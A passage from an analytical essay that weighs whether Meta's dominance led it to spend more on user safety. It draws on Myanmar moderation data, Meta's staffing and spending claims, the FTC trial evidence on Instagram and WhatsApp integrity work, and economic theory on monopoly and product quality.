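Facebook made quick progress once it tried. Of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017, it had found 13% before any user reported it. By the third quarter of 2018, that share was 63%. The share counts only posts that Facebook removed, so it could rise while many others stayed up. Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon also report that Rio saw more moderation errors in that same quarter. Still, such a large change in under a year suggests that Facebook could have made it earlier.

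Myanmar is also the hardest case for the premise that a company can repair the harm done while it waits. In 2018 Facebook could delete content it had left up in 2013, but by then the violence had happened and most of the refugees were in camps in Bangladesh.

### The warning to investors

On 1 November 2017 Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook already had about 10,000 people working on safety and security and would have 20,000 within a year. He said the spending would "significantly impact our profitability" and that protecting users mattered more than maximising profits (Facebook, *META Q3 2017 Earnings Call*, 2017).

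Facebook was very profitable when it gave this warning. Its quarterly revenue had risen 47% to $10.3 billion, and half of that was operating profit, compared with 44% a year earlier. It also held $38.3 billion in cash and securities. The chief financial officer, David Wehner, expected total expenses to grow unusually fast in 2018, by 45% to 60%, because of spending on safety, video programmes and long-term projects such as virtual reality and AI. A later fall in margins would therefore be a poor measure of Facebook's safety spending.

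An analyst asked whether the changes would reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Zuckerberg answered that people did not want false news, hate speech or bullying, so removing them would improve the product and, in the long run, the business, although the costs would come first. If he was right, Facebook's delay in making the changes had hurt its business as well as its users.

### Why 2017?

Dominance is a poor explanation for why Facebook expanded its safety staff in 2017. Its profits had been growing well before then, and it could have paid for the same expansion sooner. Meta later put its safety spending at around $5 billion a year for about 40,000 people, or $125,000 per person. At that rate, 10,000 extra people would have cost $1.25 billion a year, less than half the profit Facebook made in the third quarter of 2016 alone.

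The spending looks much more like a response to scandal than a result of dominance. In the two days before the call, Facebook testified in Congress about Russian interference in the 2016 election. It said that posts from a Russian troll farm might have reached 126 million users, according to CBS News' *Facebook Says Security Is "More Important Than Maximizing Our Profits"*. AdExchanger described the plan to double the safety staff as a recent commitment, so Facebook had apparently made it before the call, while the pressure was building.

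Congress was also considering a law on political advertising. Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook was working with legislators on it and would make its ads more transparent even if it didn't pass. The threat of law is hard to separate from the scandal, because a congressional hearing is both bad publicity and a sign that legislation may follow.

Myanmar suggests what kind of pressure worked. Private warnings from researchers and activists had little visible effect for years, and when the Myanmar government blocked the site, Facebook responded by giving it an email address. The number of Burmese-speaking reviewers reached the dozens only around the time that UN officials publicly blamed Facebook and US senators questioned Zuckerberg, who promised them in April 2018 that he would hire dozens more. In both episodes, Facebook's largest known staff increases came around the time of a hearing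 in Washington, though two cases are too few to prove a rule.

Zuckerberg said on the 2017 call that the problem was really hard, and that Facebook now used machine learning in most of its integrity work. Some of that software probably could not have existed in 2012, which is a fair excuse for weak detectors but not for having only one Burmese-speaking reviewer.

The other defence is that a company can only hire and train people so quickly. Guy Rosen, who took over Facebook's central integrity team in 2017, testified at the FTC trial that "we grew almost as fast as we could throughout these years". That may well be true of 2018, when Facebook was trying to double its safety staff in a year, but it is less convincing for the period before he took over. The FTC's lawyer pointed out that Facebook spent $15 billion buying back its own shares in 2017 and 2018, roughly what the company says it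 spent on safety from 2016 to September 2021. The buybacks show that Facebook had the money to hire faster, but not that it could have found and trained the people.

Dominance and profit do explain the size of Facebook's response. The company went from about 10,000 safety staff to over 35,000 in two years while remaining very profitable, which a company with thin margins could hardly have done. This partly supports the premise that dominance supplies the money, since Facebook's position let it pay for a huge safety operation once it had decided, for other reasons, to build one.

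### What the company says it has spent

Nearly everything known about the total comes from Meta's own statements. The table lists them with Meta's revenue for the same calendar year, except for the January 2024 claim, which is listed with 2023 revenue. The last column shows staff divided by revenue.

| Date of claim | Safety and security staff | Money claimed | Revenue | Staff per $1 billion of revenue |
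|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | about 10,000 | – | $41 billion | 240 |
| October 2019 | over 35,000 | – | $71 billion | 490 |
| September 2021 | 40,000 | over $13 billion since 2016 | $118 billion | 340 |
| January 2024 | around 40,000 | over $20 billion since 2016, around $5 billion of it in the last year | $135 billion | 300 |
| October 2024 | 40,000 | more than $50 billion since 2016 | $165 billion | 240 |
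| May 2025 | about 40,000 | about $30 billion over a decade | $201 billion | 200 |

The 2019 staff figure comes from Wagner (2021), *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts*, and the 2021 figures come from Facebook's announcement that month. Zuckerberg gave the January 2024 figures in testimony to a Senate committee, which Meta published in *Our Work to Help Provide Young People with Safe, Positive Experiences*. Rosen gave the May 2025 figures in court.

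Safety staffing grew much faster than revenue from 2017 to 2019. After 2021 staffing stopped growing, while revenue rose by about 70%. By 2025 Meta had fewer safety workers per billion dollars of revenue than in November 2017, before the expansion that Zuckerberg announced to investors.

Safety spending seems to have followed a similar pattern, from the available figures. Facebook spent $5 billion on safety in 2023, about 3.7% of its revenue. Zuckerberg's comparison of the 2019 safety budget with Facebook's revenue when it went public implies a larger share in 2019. The company took in $3.7 billion in 2011 and $5.1 billion in 2012, and even if he meant the smaller figure, the 2019 share was above 5%. Safety spending may have risen a little between 2019 and 2023, but revenue nearly doubled.

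Safety's share of revenue can fall without protection getting worse. Software may have replaced some of the work, and revenue can rise without adding anything to review. In the third quarter of 2017, for example, Facebook said the average price of an ad had gone up 35% while the number of ads shown had gone up only 10%. An advertiser who pays more for the same space creates no new posts for a moderator to read. But if the need for safety work grows more slowly than revenue, the argument for dominance is weaker, because a company can afford adequate protection well before it reaches Meta's size, and most of the revenue it adds after that goes to other things.

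### Why nobody can audit the figures

Meta's totals for safety spending do not fit together well. It claimed to have spent over $13 billion by September 2021 and over $20 billion by January 2024, including around $5 billion in the previous year. That leaves about $2 billion for the sixteen months in between, or $1.5 billion a year, compared with an average of more than $2 billion a year up to 2021. Staff numbers barely moved, so it seems unlikely that spending fell and then more than tripled. More probably, the 2024 total was several billion dollars above $20 billion, or Meta changed what it counted.

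In October 2024, Meta's head of public policy in Canada told a parliamentary committee that the company had invested more than $50 billion since 2016 (openparliament.ca, 2024). The January total plus nine months of spending at $5 billion a year comes to only about $24 billion, and converting that into Canadian dollars would close only part of the gap. Seven months after the testimony, Rosen gave a much lower figure for a longer period, so the $50 billion figure was probably a slip or included something that Meta's other totals left out.

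Wehner explained in 2017 why outsiders would struggle to check such claims. The 10,000 people included staff at partner companies, so investors could not subtract them from Facebook's 23,000 employees. The costs would be spread across the accounts, with engineers under research and development, work on ad quality under sales and marketing, and policy staff under general and administrative costs. Facebook would not report the total separately, so its auditors could check the accounts without testing a figure for safety.

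The label is also broad. Zuckerberg told investors that the new staff would review ads as well as enforce the rules on posts. A spokesman told Wagner that the 40,000 included outside contractors who moderate content. According to May, by the time of the trial Rosen was counting people who worked on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger around the world. Meta could presumably also include engineers who protect its own computers from hackers. That protection helps users, but any large company would need it.

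Headcount is an even less reliable measure of spending. The average of $125,000 per person is about ten times what a reviewer in Kuala Lumpur earned in 2018. Meta could hire thousands of such reviewers without much effect on its budget, or replace them with a few hundred engineers and spend more. Calculating a real safety share would require a fixed definition, a breakdown by type of work, and an auditor with access to both.

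### The changes of January 2025

Meta loosened its enforcement in January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office. Its *Human rights report* describes the changes. The company ended third-party fact-checking in the United States but kept it elsewhere. In its place, Meta began to introduce Community Notes, which users write and which appear only if enough contributors who have usually disagreed rate them helpful. It rewrote its rules on hateful conduct to allow more discussion of subjects such as immigration and gender. Its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and Meta would wait for users to report lesser ones. It also required more confidence from those systems before they removed a post.

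Meta changed its moderation to make fewer mistakes, and wrongly deleting someone's post is also a harm. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) uses Meta's own data to show that Facebook's removals for violence and incitement fell from 11.5 million in the second half of 2024 to 1.4 million in the second half of 2025. Removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million to 2.5 million over the same period. The share of removed hateful conduct that Meta found itself, without a user's report, fell from 95% before the change to between 66% and 74% a year later.

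Meta says this did little harm. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it estimated that the share of content views that broke its rules, which it calls prevalence, stayed about the same for most kinds of content. Prevalence rose for nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying and harassment on Facebook. Meta attributed these increases largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and labelled the samples. It also said that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct.

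Meta measures prevalence against its own rules, so the remarks about immigrants that it now permits no longer count as violations, however many people see them. If prevalence really held steady while removals fell by four-fifths or more, much of the earlier effort had gone on posts that hardly anyone saw or that broke no rule, and a large part of Meta's moderation had done little for safety. The accuracy figures are hard to use because Meta first published them globally in that report, so they give no baseline from before January 2025.

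To test Facebook's moderation, Human Rights Myanmar collected 232 Facebook posts over the year to July 2026 that it judged to be hate speech under international standards. More than half were aimed at the Rohingya. After a month, 132 had disappeared, whether because Facebook's systems caught them, other users reported them or the people who posted them deleted them. The group reported the remaining 100 through ordinary accounts, and Facebook removed three. It removed another 13 on appeal, which left 84 posts, or 36% of the original 232, still up.

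Many of the rejections came exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report. The group suspects that Facebook may have closed some reports automatically when they reached a deadline, but says it can't tell. The posts were not a random sample, and without a similar test from 2024 nobody can attribute the result to the new policy. Facebook had far better defences in Myanmar in 2026 than in 2014, but a user there who reported hate speech that had been up for a month still had little chance of getting it removed.

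The January changes are a problem for the idea that a dominant firm will keep spending on safety, because Meta was richer than ever and chose to enforce less. They do not prove that it spent less, since Rosen still counted about 40,000 people that May. But Meta said in December 2025 that newer AI models had outperformed its existing software and human reviewers in one test of spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities. It planned to adopt such models over the next few years and use less human review where they could do the work. The number of moderators may therefore fall from 2026 whether or not protection gets worse, so the headcount that Meta has cited since 2017 will become a poorer measure of its effort.

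## Was Instagram safer because Facebook owned it?

At Aspen in 2019, Zuckerberg said Instagram was one of the apps that could use defences Facebook had already built. Six years later, he and several colleagues testified about Instagram's history in a trial that could have forced Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp.

The FTC, which enforces competition law in the United States, had sued Facebook at the end of 2020. It claimed that the company held a monopoly in "personal social networking", roughly helping people share with friends and family, and had protected that monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Meta denied having a monopoly. It also argued that the purchases had benefited users, partly because its "tools and expertise" had helped Instagram attack its integrity problems "at scale".

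Before the trial, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) ruled that Meta could not rely on such a benefit if the justification was only a pretext, or if Instagram could have achieved the same benefit without the purchase. In his 2019 remarks, Zuckerberg described what Facebook had done for Instagram, but not what Instagram could have built or bought for itself.

Because Meta made this claim, internal documents about child safety also became evidence in the competition case. May reports that the company asked the judge, James Boasberg, to exclude "inflammatory material" about harm to users. He refused because the FTC wanted to use it to rebut what Meta said about integrity.

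The FTC called the safety benefit an afterthought. According to the *Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025), nobody mentioned it to Facebook's board when the board considered buying either company, and Zuckerberg had written that he wanted to "neutralize a potential competitor". The findings are one side's account of the trial, though they cite testimony and documents throughout. Zuckerberg's motive mattered legally, but it has little bearing on whether Instagram's users ended up safer.

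### Could Instagram have managed alone?

The FTC's expert on integrity was Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University. In *Expert Opinion of Prof. Damon McCoy*, McCoy (2025) examined whether Instagram had needed Facebook to buy it and whether the promised benefits arrived. The first question depended on how well Instagram was coping in 2012, whether it could have kept improving, and whether Facebook's techniques were unique.

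Some of his evidence on need comes from emails that Instagram's staff exchanged in August 2012, a few weeks before the sale closed. On 1 August one of them, Dan Toffey, warned that spam had reached a critical point. Instagram faced five to seven kinds at once, and staff had to open almost every suspect profile, so reviews took three or four times as long. Mike Krieger, the co-founder, promised to make the problem a priority. The next day Toffey reported "huge dividends" from the new filters, but Krieger expected the spammers to return.

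McCoy took these emails as evidence of a capable team. They also suggest that a few people were fighting spam largely by hand while the number of users grew rapidly, and they don't show how the same team would have coped with a billion users. But Instagram could get help elsewhere. It was already using an outside company, CrowdFlower, to work through its review queues around the clock. In June 2012 an investor offered to introduce Kevin Systrom, the other co-founder, to Impermium, an anti-spam firm. Systrom declined, saying Instagram was "tackling the spam thing pretty well".

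Systrom testified that he saw no reason an independent Instagram could not have kept fighting spam or expanded its response to other bad content. A founder may overrate what his company could have done alone. But Zuckerberg, who had less reason to play down the difficulty, testified that spam was "a nuanced problem, but it's not rocket science". The concession was awkward for Meta because its best evidence that it had helped Instagram was about spam.

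Arturo Bejar, who used to run site integrity at Facebook, testified that larger social media services under similar pressure, including Google, Twitter and Snapchat, had built equivalent systems. His testimony is good evidence that a service did not need Facebook as its owner to build them. It is weaker evidence on whether the service needed to be large, though Instagram was widely expected to become large anyway.

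Meta could make the more modest claim that Instagram improved faster under its ownership than it would have alone. That may be true even if Instagram would eventually have built everything itself, and a few years of better protection are worth having. The claim depends on how quickly Facebook's systems worked on Instagram and how many people Facebook assigned to the job.

### How much of Facebook's system carried over?

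Louis Brandy, an engineer who had spent years building Facebook's integrity systems, gave a conference talk in October 2014. McCoy cited the talk in his report, and Meta's lawyer Leslie Pope played a clip of it while cross-examining him. May quotes Brandy calling the Instagram purchase a "supremely incredible test" for his team's reusable anti-spam tools. By 2014, Brandy said, the system was dealing with spam and abuse on both apps "without much effort". Although he was praising his own team's work, his account deserves a good deal of weight because he knew the system well and spoke six years before the FTC sued.

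Other engineers described connecting Instagram to Facebook's tools as a harder job. Gregg Stefancik, another former head of site integrity, testified that it "wasn't plug and play" because Instagram ran on different underlying software. Bejar said that engineers on both sides had to build the connections. They also had to create new models, because the information available about an Instagram account differed from what Facebook had on its own users.

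An internal presentation from April 2014, six months before Brandy's talk, described most of the tool connections for Instagram user support as "one-off hacks". It estimated that Instagram would need to hire 65 people to review reports about profiles at the volume it was then receiving. According to McCoy's timeline, Facebook briefly took over Instagram's spam work in 2015, then went back to concentrating on its own app and handed it back.

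Both accounts could be true if spam tools carried over more easily than other tools. A burst of identical comments looks much the same on any app. But when Instagram tried to use Facebook's "civic" classifiers in October 2018, many of the signals the classifiers relied on did not exist on Instagram. The staff who reported this asked Facebook to design its classifiers with Instagram in mind from the start.

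The saving from common ownership therefore varies by tool. Suppose a tool costs F to build for one app and a fraction k of F to adapt for a second. Two separate companies would spend 2F, while a single owner would spend (1 + k)F and save (1 − k)F. Brandy's remark implies that k was close to zero for spam. It was evidently much higher for the civic classifiers, and if engineers have to rebuild a tool from scratch, k is 1 and the owner saves nothing. Zuckerberg's account of building once and using everywhere assumes that k is near zero for every tool.

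Before the purchase, Facebook used PhotoDNA, a tool for recognising known images of child sexual abuse, and Instagram did not. In a May 2014 email, an Instagram employee called Facebook "an industry leader in this area" and said that Instagram could draw on its expertise. In court, Boasberg told McCoy that the email seemed to contradict his argument. McCoy replied that Instagram could have had the tool for free.

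A document supported him, showing that in February 2012 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which takes reports of such images in the United States, told Instagram about PhotoDNA when the company registered with it. Stefancik also testified, in testimony the FTC cites, that Instagram was not fully connected to PhotoDNA, a free tool, until almost two years after Facebook announced the purchase. Facebook's experience of reviewing the images and its contacts in the industry were harder to get elsewhere, and they may have been more useful to Instagram than the software.

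The email's praise is also somewhat unreliable. The email appears to be a reply to Apple, whose executives had complained about pornography on Instagram, so its author had a clear reason to make Instagram's defences sound good. Nine days after the complaint, volunteers from Facebook's safety teams helped block about 60 hashtags, each with roughly 10,000 photos or more and some with over 900,000. An independent Instagram could not have borrowed those volunteers. But the hashtags had accumulated those photos while Facebook owned the app, and the clean-up came only after Apple complained.

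### Where the engineers went

Instagram had one engineer working full-time on integrity in March 2013. Four years later, Systrom asked for more. Zuckerberg replied on 19 April 2017 that he had about 50 engineers to assign and would give about 25 to integrity, 12 to video and 12 to groups. He wrote that he had not been tracking Instagram's needs and would now include them, but that Instagram probably would not get the 13 engineers it wanted in the near term. He said Facebook was facing "more extreme issues", including a murder.

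Systrom forwarded the reply to colleagues and told them he didn't think Zuckerberg understood the urgency. That June, Mosseri, who was still running Facebook's News Feed, agreed that Instagram was "underinvested in integrity relative to its scale and importance to the business", but he wasn't sure he could find any people for it. Systrom complained the same month that the company's central integrity team concentrated on Facebook. He thought it silly to protect 1.9 billion people and ignore 750 million.

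Zuckerberg's choice was defensible as triage. If good engineers are scarce, a company should send them where the harm is worst, and Facebook had more users and apparently worse problems. But this kind of triage is a disadvantage of sharing an owner, because an independent Instagram would not have had to compete with Facebook for engineers.

The exchange also weakens Rosen's testimony that his teams grew almost as fast as they could. A hiring shortage would explain slow growth, but in April 2017 Zuckerberg already had the engineers and assigned about half of them to video and groups, though he said he might move some of them to integrity later.

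In March 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and Zuckerberg promised more investment in safety. Systrom testified that he was told Instagram would get "zero" of the new positions, although it had about a billion users, some 40% of Facebook's total. He could not remember how many positions there were. That June, Zuckerberg told several teams, including integrity, to keep Facebook as their main target "even if there are low-hanging fruit in other apps". The instruction supports Systrom's recollection. But one document lists 29 engineers on Instagram's well-being team in May 2018, and another lists 53 integrity engineers at Instagram early in 2019. If both counted the same team, "zero" probably describes one round of hiring and not everything Instagram received that year.

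The second document, a request for staff that McCoy dates to February 2019, has the clearest figures. Facebook's app had 290 integrity engineers to Instagram's 53, which was half of what Instagram's size and use would justify. The company was tracking 23 high-priority problems and scoring how close each app was to having a measurable way of reducing them. It expected Facebook to reach 84% by the end of the year. Instagram's score would depend on its staff:

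| Option for 2019 | Extra staff | Instagram's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Existing budget | 0 | 42% |
| "Improved" | 67 | 54% |
| "Parity" | 149 | 84% |

The first 67 people would add 12 percentage points, and the next 82 would add 30. Perhaps a team needs a minimum number of people before it can make much progress. But staff who want the larger budget also have a reason to make the smaller one look like poor value, so the percentages are best read as part of a budget request. Systrom's complaints call for the same caution.

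Rosen's message from the same year is harder to discount, because he ran integrity for the whole company and was not lobbying for Instagram. He wrote that Instagram's integrity work was underfunded and that this was "deliberate", because he had discussed it with Zuckerberg, who thought Instagram had "another year or two to catch up".

The FTC's lawyer contrasted this decision with the $15 billion Facebook spent on share buybacks in 2017 and 2018. Even at a generous $500,000 each, all 149 people requested would have cost about $75 million a year, or 1% of Facebook's average annual spending on buybacks in those two years. Facebook could easily have afforded parity for Instagram but did not make it a priority.

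By then, staff knew that children were at risk. In December 2018 an internal assessment put Instagram in the lowest category, "risk", on nine problems. The February request listed inappropriate interactions with children among the areas where Instagram was behind. In June 2019 an internal investigation found that minors made up 27% of the accounts Instagram suggested following to adults whom the investigators classed as "groomers", compared with 7% for adults in general. Instagram had recommended nearly two million minors to these "groomers" in three months, and 22% of those recommendations led to a follow request.

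The investigation also traced the problem of adults commenting on minors' posts to a policy that did not mention comments, a lack of resources for preventing them, and default settings that let anyone comment. More engineers would have helped with some of this, but the default settings look more like a product decision, which an understaffed company can also change.

In the same month as these findings, Mosseri, by then head of Instagram, warned the Code Conference that a split would make the app harder to protect. He may have been right that losing Facebook's tools would hurt, but he did not mention that Instagram had about half the integrity engineers its staff thought it should have, or that Facebook controlled both the tools and the engineers.

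### What McCoy could not measure

Meta did not have the figures needed to apply McCoy's second test, whether the benefits arrived. It told the FTC that it had not systematically collected figures on objectionable content for any of its apps before the last quarter of 2017. It then began to measure prevalence (how often users see rule-breaking content), but only on Facebook. Instagram's prevalence figures start in 2021, nine years after the purchase. The FTC notes that at the end of 2024 Meta still had no prevalence figure for spam on Instagram. Brandy's claim about spam, the most specific benefit anyone described, therefore can't be checked against how much spam users saw.

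The later figures are too limited to help much. The FTC says that several kinds of harmful content on Instagram showed no improvement between the first measurement and the end of 2024, and that violent and graphic content had become more prevalent since early 2021. Even a large improvement over those years would not show what Instagram gained between 2012 and 2020.

McCoy had to rely on documents and testimony instead. He concluded that he could not verify the benefits and that Instagram's safety failures were "likely caused" by a lack of resources. The first conclusion is sound, but the second needs more evidence than he had, because without measurements nobody can say how much harm the missing engineers would have prevented. The lack of data that stops Meta from proving it helped Instagram also makes it hard for the FTC to prove that Meta made Instagram worse.

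He was testifying as an expert at a trial for the first time, and May describes him as flustered at times and struggling to find documents in his binders. He agreed that the industry has no standard for integrity work, and that he had never claimed Meta fell short of best practice. Pope also showed him praise for Facebook's systems from Systrom, Krieger and other Instagram staff.

McCoy was nervous and performed poorly as a witness, but he may still be right, and his performance does not change the staffing figures or Rosen's message. His admission about best practice matters more because it makes it harder to argue that Instagram was worse off than it would have been elsewhere, although a company can follow its industry's best practice and still give one of its apps too few people to carry it out.

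### WhatsApp

Zuckerberg also named WhatsApp in 2019 as one of the apps that shared Facebook's defences. WhatsApp had its own ways of catching spammers before Facebook bought it in 2014. Jan Koum, its co-founder, testified that it looked for new accounts that sent the same message to 100 people outside their address books. It also blocked numbers that many users had reported, and detected automated senders by how fast they sent messages. Koum said the company would have hired specialists to improve these methods, as it had for every other problem.

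Facebook connected WhatsApp to some of its spam tools in late 2015 or early 2016, but WhatsApp still had no formal integrity team in January 2018. An internal review in May 2019, a month before Zuckerberg spoke at Aspen, found that WhatsApp was the "least centralized" of the company's apps and that its own team was responsible for handling all its problems. As late as November 2020, Rosen wrote that his central team "doesn't do much" on WhatsApp.

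Encryption may be a good technical reason for the delay. Only the sender and the recipient can read a WhatsApp message, so a classifier on the company's servers can't examine its text. Brian Acton, the other co-founder, testified that work on the encryption had begun before Facebook bought WhatsApp. If encryption explains the delay, Facebook did not neglect WhatsApp, but the example still doesn't support Zuckerberg's argument, because common ownership could give WhatsApp only the tools that work without reading messages.

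Nobody can measure the results here either. Meta keeps no prevalence figures for WhatsApp. It has a yearly count of the accounts it banned, but only since 2020, and a rising count could mean either better detection or more abuse.

### The ruling

Boasberg did not need to settle this dispute to decide the case, and he showed little patience with it during the trial. When Meta's lawyers began to list the company's moderation systems, he called the subject "an ancillary point" and asked both sides to speed up.

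Judge Boasberg ruled on 18 November 2025, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The FTC had to prove that Meta has monopoly power now and that it keeps that power by unfair means, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Boasberg decided the case "on the first element alone". He found that Facebook and Instagram compete with TikTok and YouTube, and that Meta's apps account for only about 30% of the time Americans spend in that market. Excluding YouTube would raise the share to 54% on the FTC's own expert's figures, which he still considered too low. Because he found no monopoly, he did not have to decide whether buying Instagram had improved its safety.

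Meta can cite Boasberg's finding that its apps had "continuously improved". He also did not believe that users would prefer the versions of ten years ago. But he was discussing new features, advertising, user surveys and posts from friends, and an app can add short videos that people love while still recommending children to adults who might harm them.

He also wrote that the FTC had to show that Meta has monopoly power today, "whether or not" it had such power before. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether Facebook was dominant when Zuckerberg turned down Instagram's requests, which is the period that matters for the argument about dominance and safety.

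The case is not over, because the FTC has appealed (Verdict, *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions*). In May 2026 it told the appeals court that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued, not when the case came to trial (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). Meta replied in August that he was right to look at the present (Koenig, 2026, *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal*). The FTC was still pressing its appeal on 6 October (MediaPost, 2026, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*). If it wins, a court may have to decide whether the purchase made Instagram safer.

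### An independent Instagram

Answering this question requires a comparison with an Instagram that Facebook never bought, which doesn't exist. Boasberg faced the same difficulty in assessing the quality of Meta's apps in general, and wrote that proof of a product being worse than "some unknown counterfactual is elusive".

In May 2018 Zuckerberg estimated that an independent Instagram would have had 300 to 400 million monthly users, about as many as Twitter or Snapchat, when the real one had about a billion. The FTC thinks this is too low. If the estimate is roughly right, an independent Instagram with 350 million users would have needed about 19 integrity engineers to match the real one's ratio of 53 for a billion users. Nineteen is too few, because the company would also have had to build or rent what the real Instagram got from Facebook's central teams. Still, the real Instagram had so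 few integrity engineers for its size that a much smaller company could plausibly have done as well.

An independent Instagram might also have done worse. McCoy thought it unlikely that an independent Instagram would have deprived its own integrity work of resources. But Facebook had no parent company to hold it back, and Rosen and Mosseri both conceded at the trial that it had underinvested in integrity before 2017. Founders who answer only to themselves and their investors can neglect safety too. Systrom's emails from 2017 suggest that he would have spent more than Zuckerberg allowed him, but he was asking for Facebook's engineers and might have assigned fewer if they had come from his own company.

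There is much better evidence of what Facebook chose to do than of what Instagram would have done alone. Facebook shared some useful tools, which probably helped most against spam. It also kept Instagram short of engineers when it could afford to hire more, and its executives knew about the shortage. One purchase isn't enough to tell whether the help or the shortage mattered more, and comparing Instagram with WhatsApp adds little because WhatsApp shared much less with Facebook. But the record undermines the assumption that a rich owner will share its resources with every app it owns.

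Meta had a chance to test whether its central systems made Instagram safer. In October 2018, it was moving Instagram's detection and enforcement to a central team one policy area at a time, with five under way and another twenty to come. It could have compared how much harmful content users saw in the areas that had moved with how much they saw in the areas that had not. That would have been a fair test as long as the first five areas were not unusually easy or hard. But Meta did not start measuring the prevalence of harmful content on Instagram until 2021.

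## Does a dominant company spend what it can afford?

Profit gives a company the money to protect its users, but companies usually do so because they fear that users or advertisers will leave, or that somebody will sue. A dominant company has more money and less to fear, so dominance could raise or lower its safety spending.

### An invented example

Suppose a safety measure costs $100 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion expects that without the measure some users will go to a rival, losing it 2% of its revenue, or $200 million, so it adopts the measure. Another company has revenue of $40 billion and users with nowhere else to go. It expects to lose only 0.2%, or $80 million, so it doesn't adopt the measure, although it could afford it far more easily.

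In this example, a larger company has more reason to pay for the safety measure if the share of revenue at risk is the same. The measure pays for itself when that share is above C/R, where C is the cost of the measure and R is the company's revenue. This threshold is 1% for the smaller company and 0.25% for the larger one. The larger company still refuses because its revenue is four times as high but the share at risk is a tenth as large. If the measure consisted mostly of human review, its cost would grow with the company, and the larger company would not have a lower threshold.

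Fines and lost business complicate the sum. A company that cares only about profit will adopt a measure if:

ℓR + L > C + uR

Without the measure, the company would lose a share ℓ of its revenue and expect to pay L in fines and damages. The measure itself takes away a share u of revenue, for instance because people spend less time on the app. This cost grows as fast as revenue, so it remains just as large a share of revenue as the company grows. If the measure reduces use enough to lose 0.5% of revenue, the $40 billion company gives up $200 million a year on top of the $100 million. The measure would then pay for itself only if the company expected more than $220 million a year in fines and damages without it.

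Managers can also decide to do more than is profitable, as Zuckerberg said he did when he cut viral video, but that depends on who controls the company, not on its market position.

### What economic theory predicts

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1975 why a monopolist may choose the wrong level of quality. When it decides whether to improve a product, it considers how much the improvement is worth to the customers who are close to leaving, because they limit what it can charge. It has little reason to consider how much the improvement is worth to its other customers.

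Suppose a service has 100 subscribers, who each pay $100 a year. Ninety are loyal, and a new protection would be worth $5 a year to each of them. The other ten are close to leaving, and it would be worth only $1 a year to each. The company can add the protection and raise the price by $1, which brings in $100. A bigger rise would drive away the ten and lose more than it gained. If the protection costs $200, the company won't provide it, even though it is worth $460 to the subscribers. If the values were reversed, the company could charge $5 more and collect $500, so it would provide the protection even though it is worth only $140 to the subscribers, less than it costs. In Spence's theory, then, a monopolist may provide too little quality or too much, depending on whether the customers who might leave value it less or more than those who will stay.

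The same reasoning applies to free services, where users put up with advertising and data collection instead of paying money. It is especially discouraging for compulsive use, because people who use an app compulsively are, almost by definition, among the least likely to leave it. A company that watches for departures will get little warning from them, even in a market with many competitors.

Michael Keeley's 1990 study of American banks found that those with more market power took fewer risks. The usual explanation is that a bank with a protected, profitable position would lose something valuable if it failed, so it has more reason to avoid risks than a bank in a crowded market. By the same reasoning, a dominant platform should be careful about anything that could destroy its position.

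The comparison with banks is weaker when the harm falls on users. A bank that makes reckless loans may fail, which hurts its shareholders. When a platform recommends a child to a dangerous adult, the child suffers, and the platform usually carries on as before. Keeley's result gives a reason to expect caution only where harm to users could seriously threaten the company, and that depends mostly on courts and legislators.

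### Users and advertisers who could not easily leave

Dina Srinivasan, a lawyer and former advertising executive, argued in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019) that Facebook treated its users worse once they had fewer alternatives. By her account, the company had competed with Myspace and others by promising better privacy. When it tried in 2007 to tell people's friends what they had bought on other websites, users objected and it backed down. As its rivals disappeared, it introduced the kind of tracking across other websites that users had earlier resisted. She considers worse privacy terms equivalent to a price increase, since users don't pay money for the service.

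The timing fits, but advertising firms with plenty of competitors also began to track people more closely in the same years as the technology improved, so some of the change would probably have come in a competitive market too. Users may also have thought that a better free service was worth the loss of privacy. That doesn't apply to people who disliked the new terms and stayed only because their friends were there. Srinivasan's history makes it plausible that there were many such people, but doesn't include a count.

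In July 2020, civil rights groups persuaded more than a thousand companies to stop buying advertisements on Facebook for the month, in protest at how it handled hate speech. Facebook's revenue for that quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier. The pandemic was moving a lot of shopping and advertising online, so revenue might have grown faster without the boycott. But Facebook sold advertisements to millions of small businesses, and many of them depended on it for customers. If such a well-known campaign put so little revenue at risk, ordinary complaints from advertisers can't have put much pressure on the company.

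### Meta's case that safety is good for business

Meta has long denied that it gives up safety for profit. In 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents about risks to teenagers, Zuckerberg wrote that the charge was "just not true". That year Monika Bickert, then the head of content policy, wrote in *Helping People Have Safe Experiences Is Best for Our Business* that people don't want to see harmful content and advertisers don't want to appear next to it, so Meta had "always had the commercial incentive" to remove it.

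She could point to some results. Views of hate speech on Facebook had almost halved in three quarters, to about five in every 10,000 views. Of the hate speech Meta removed, it found 97% before anyone reported it, up from 23% a few years earlier. She also wrote that Meta's safety budget of more than $5 billion was the largest of any technology company, "even adjusted for scale". If correct, that claim was good evidence for the premise that a dominant company will spend its money on safety, but nobody outside Meta can check it.

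Bickert's argument is convincing for spam, and for abuse that most users find repellent. Removing these things makes the app more pleasant, so ℓ is high and u is low or even negative. The argument also helps explain why Meta built large moderation teams. The boycott suggests that she overestimated advertisers' influence, and in a field experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that reducing toxic content can reduce engagement. Both points concern how strong Meta's incentive to moderate is, but it clearly has one.

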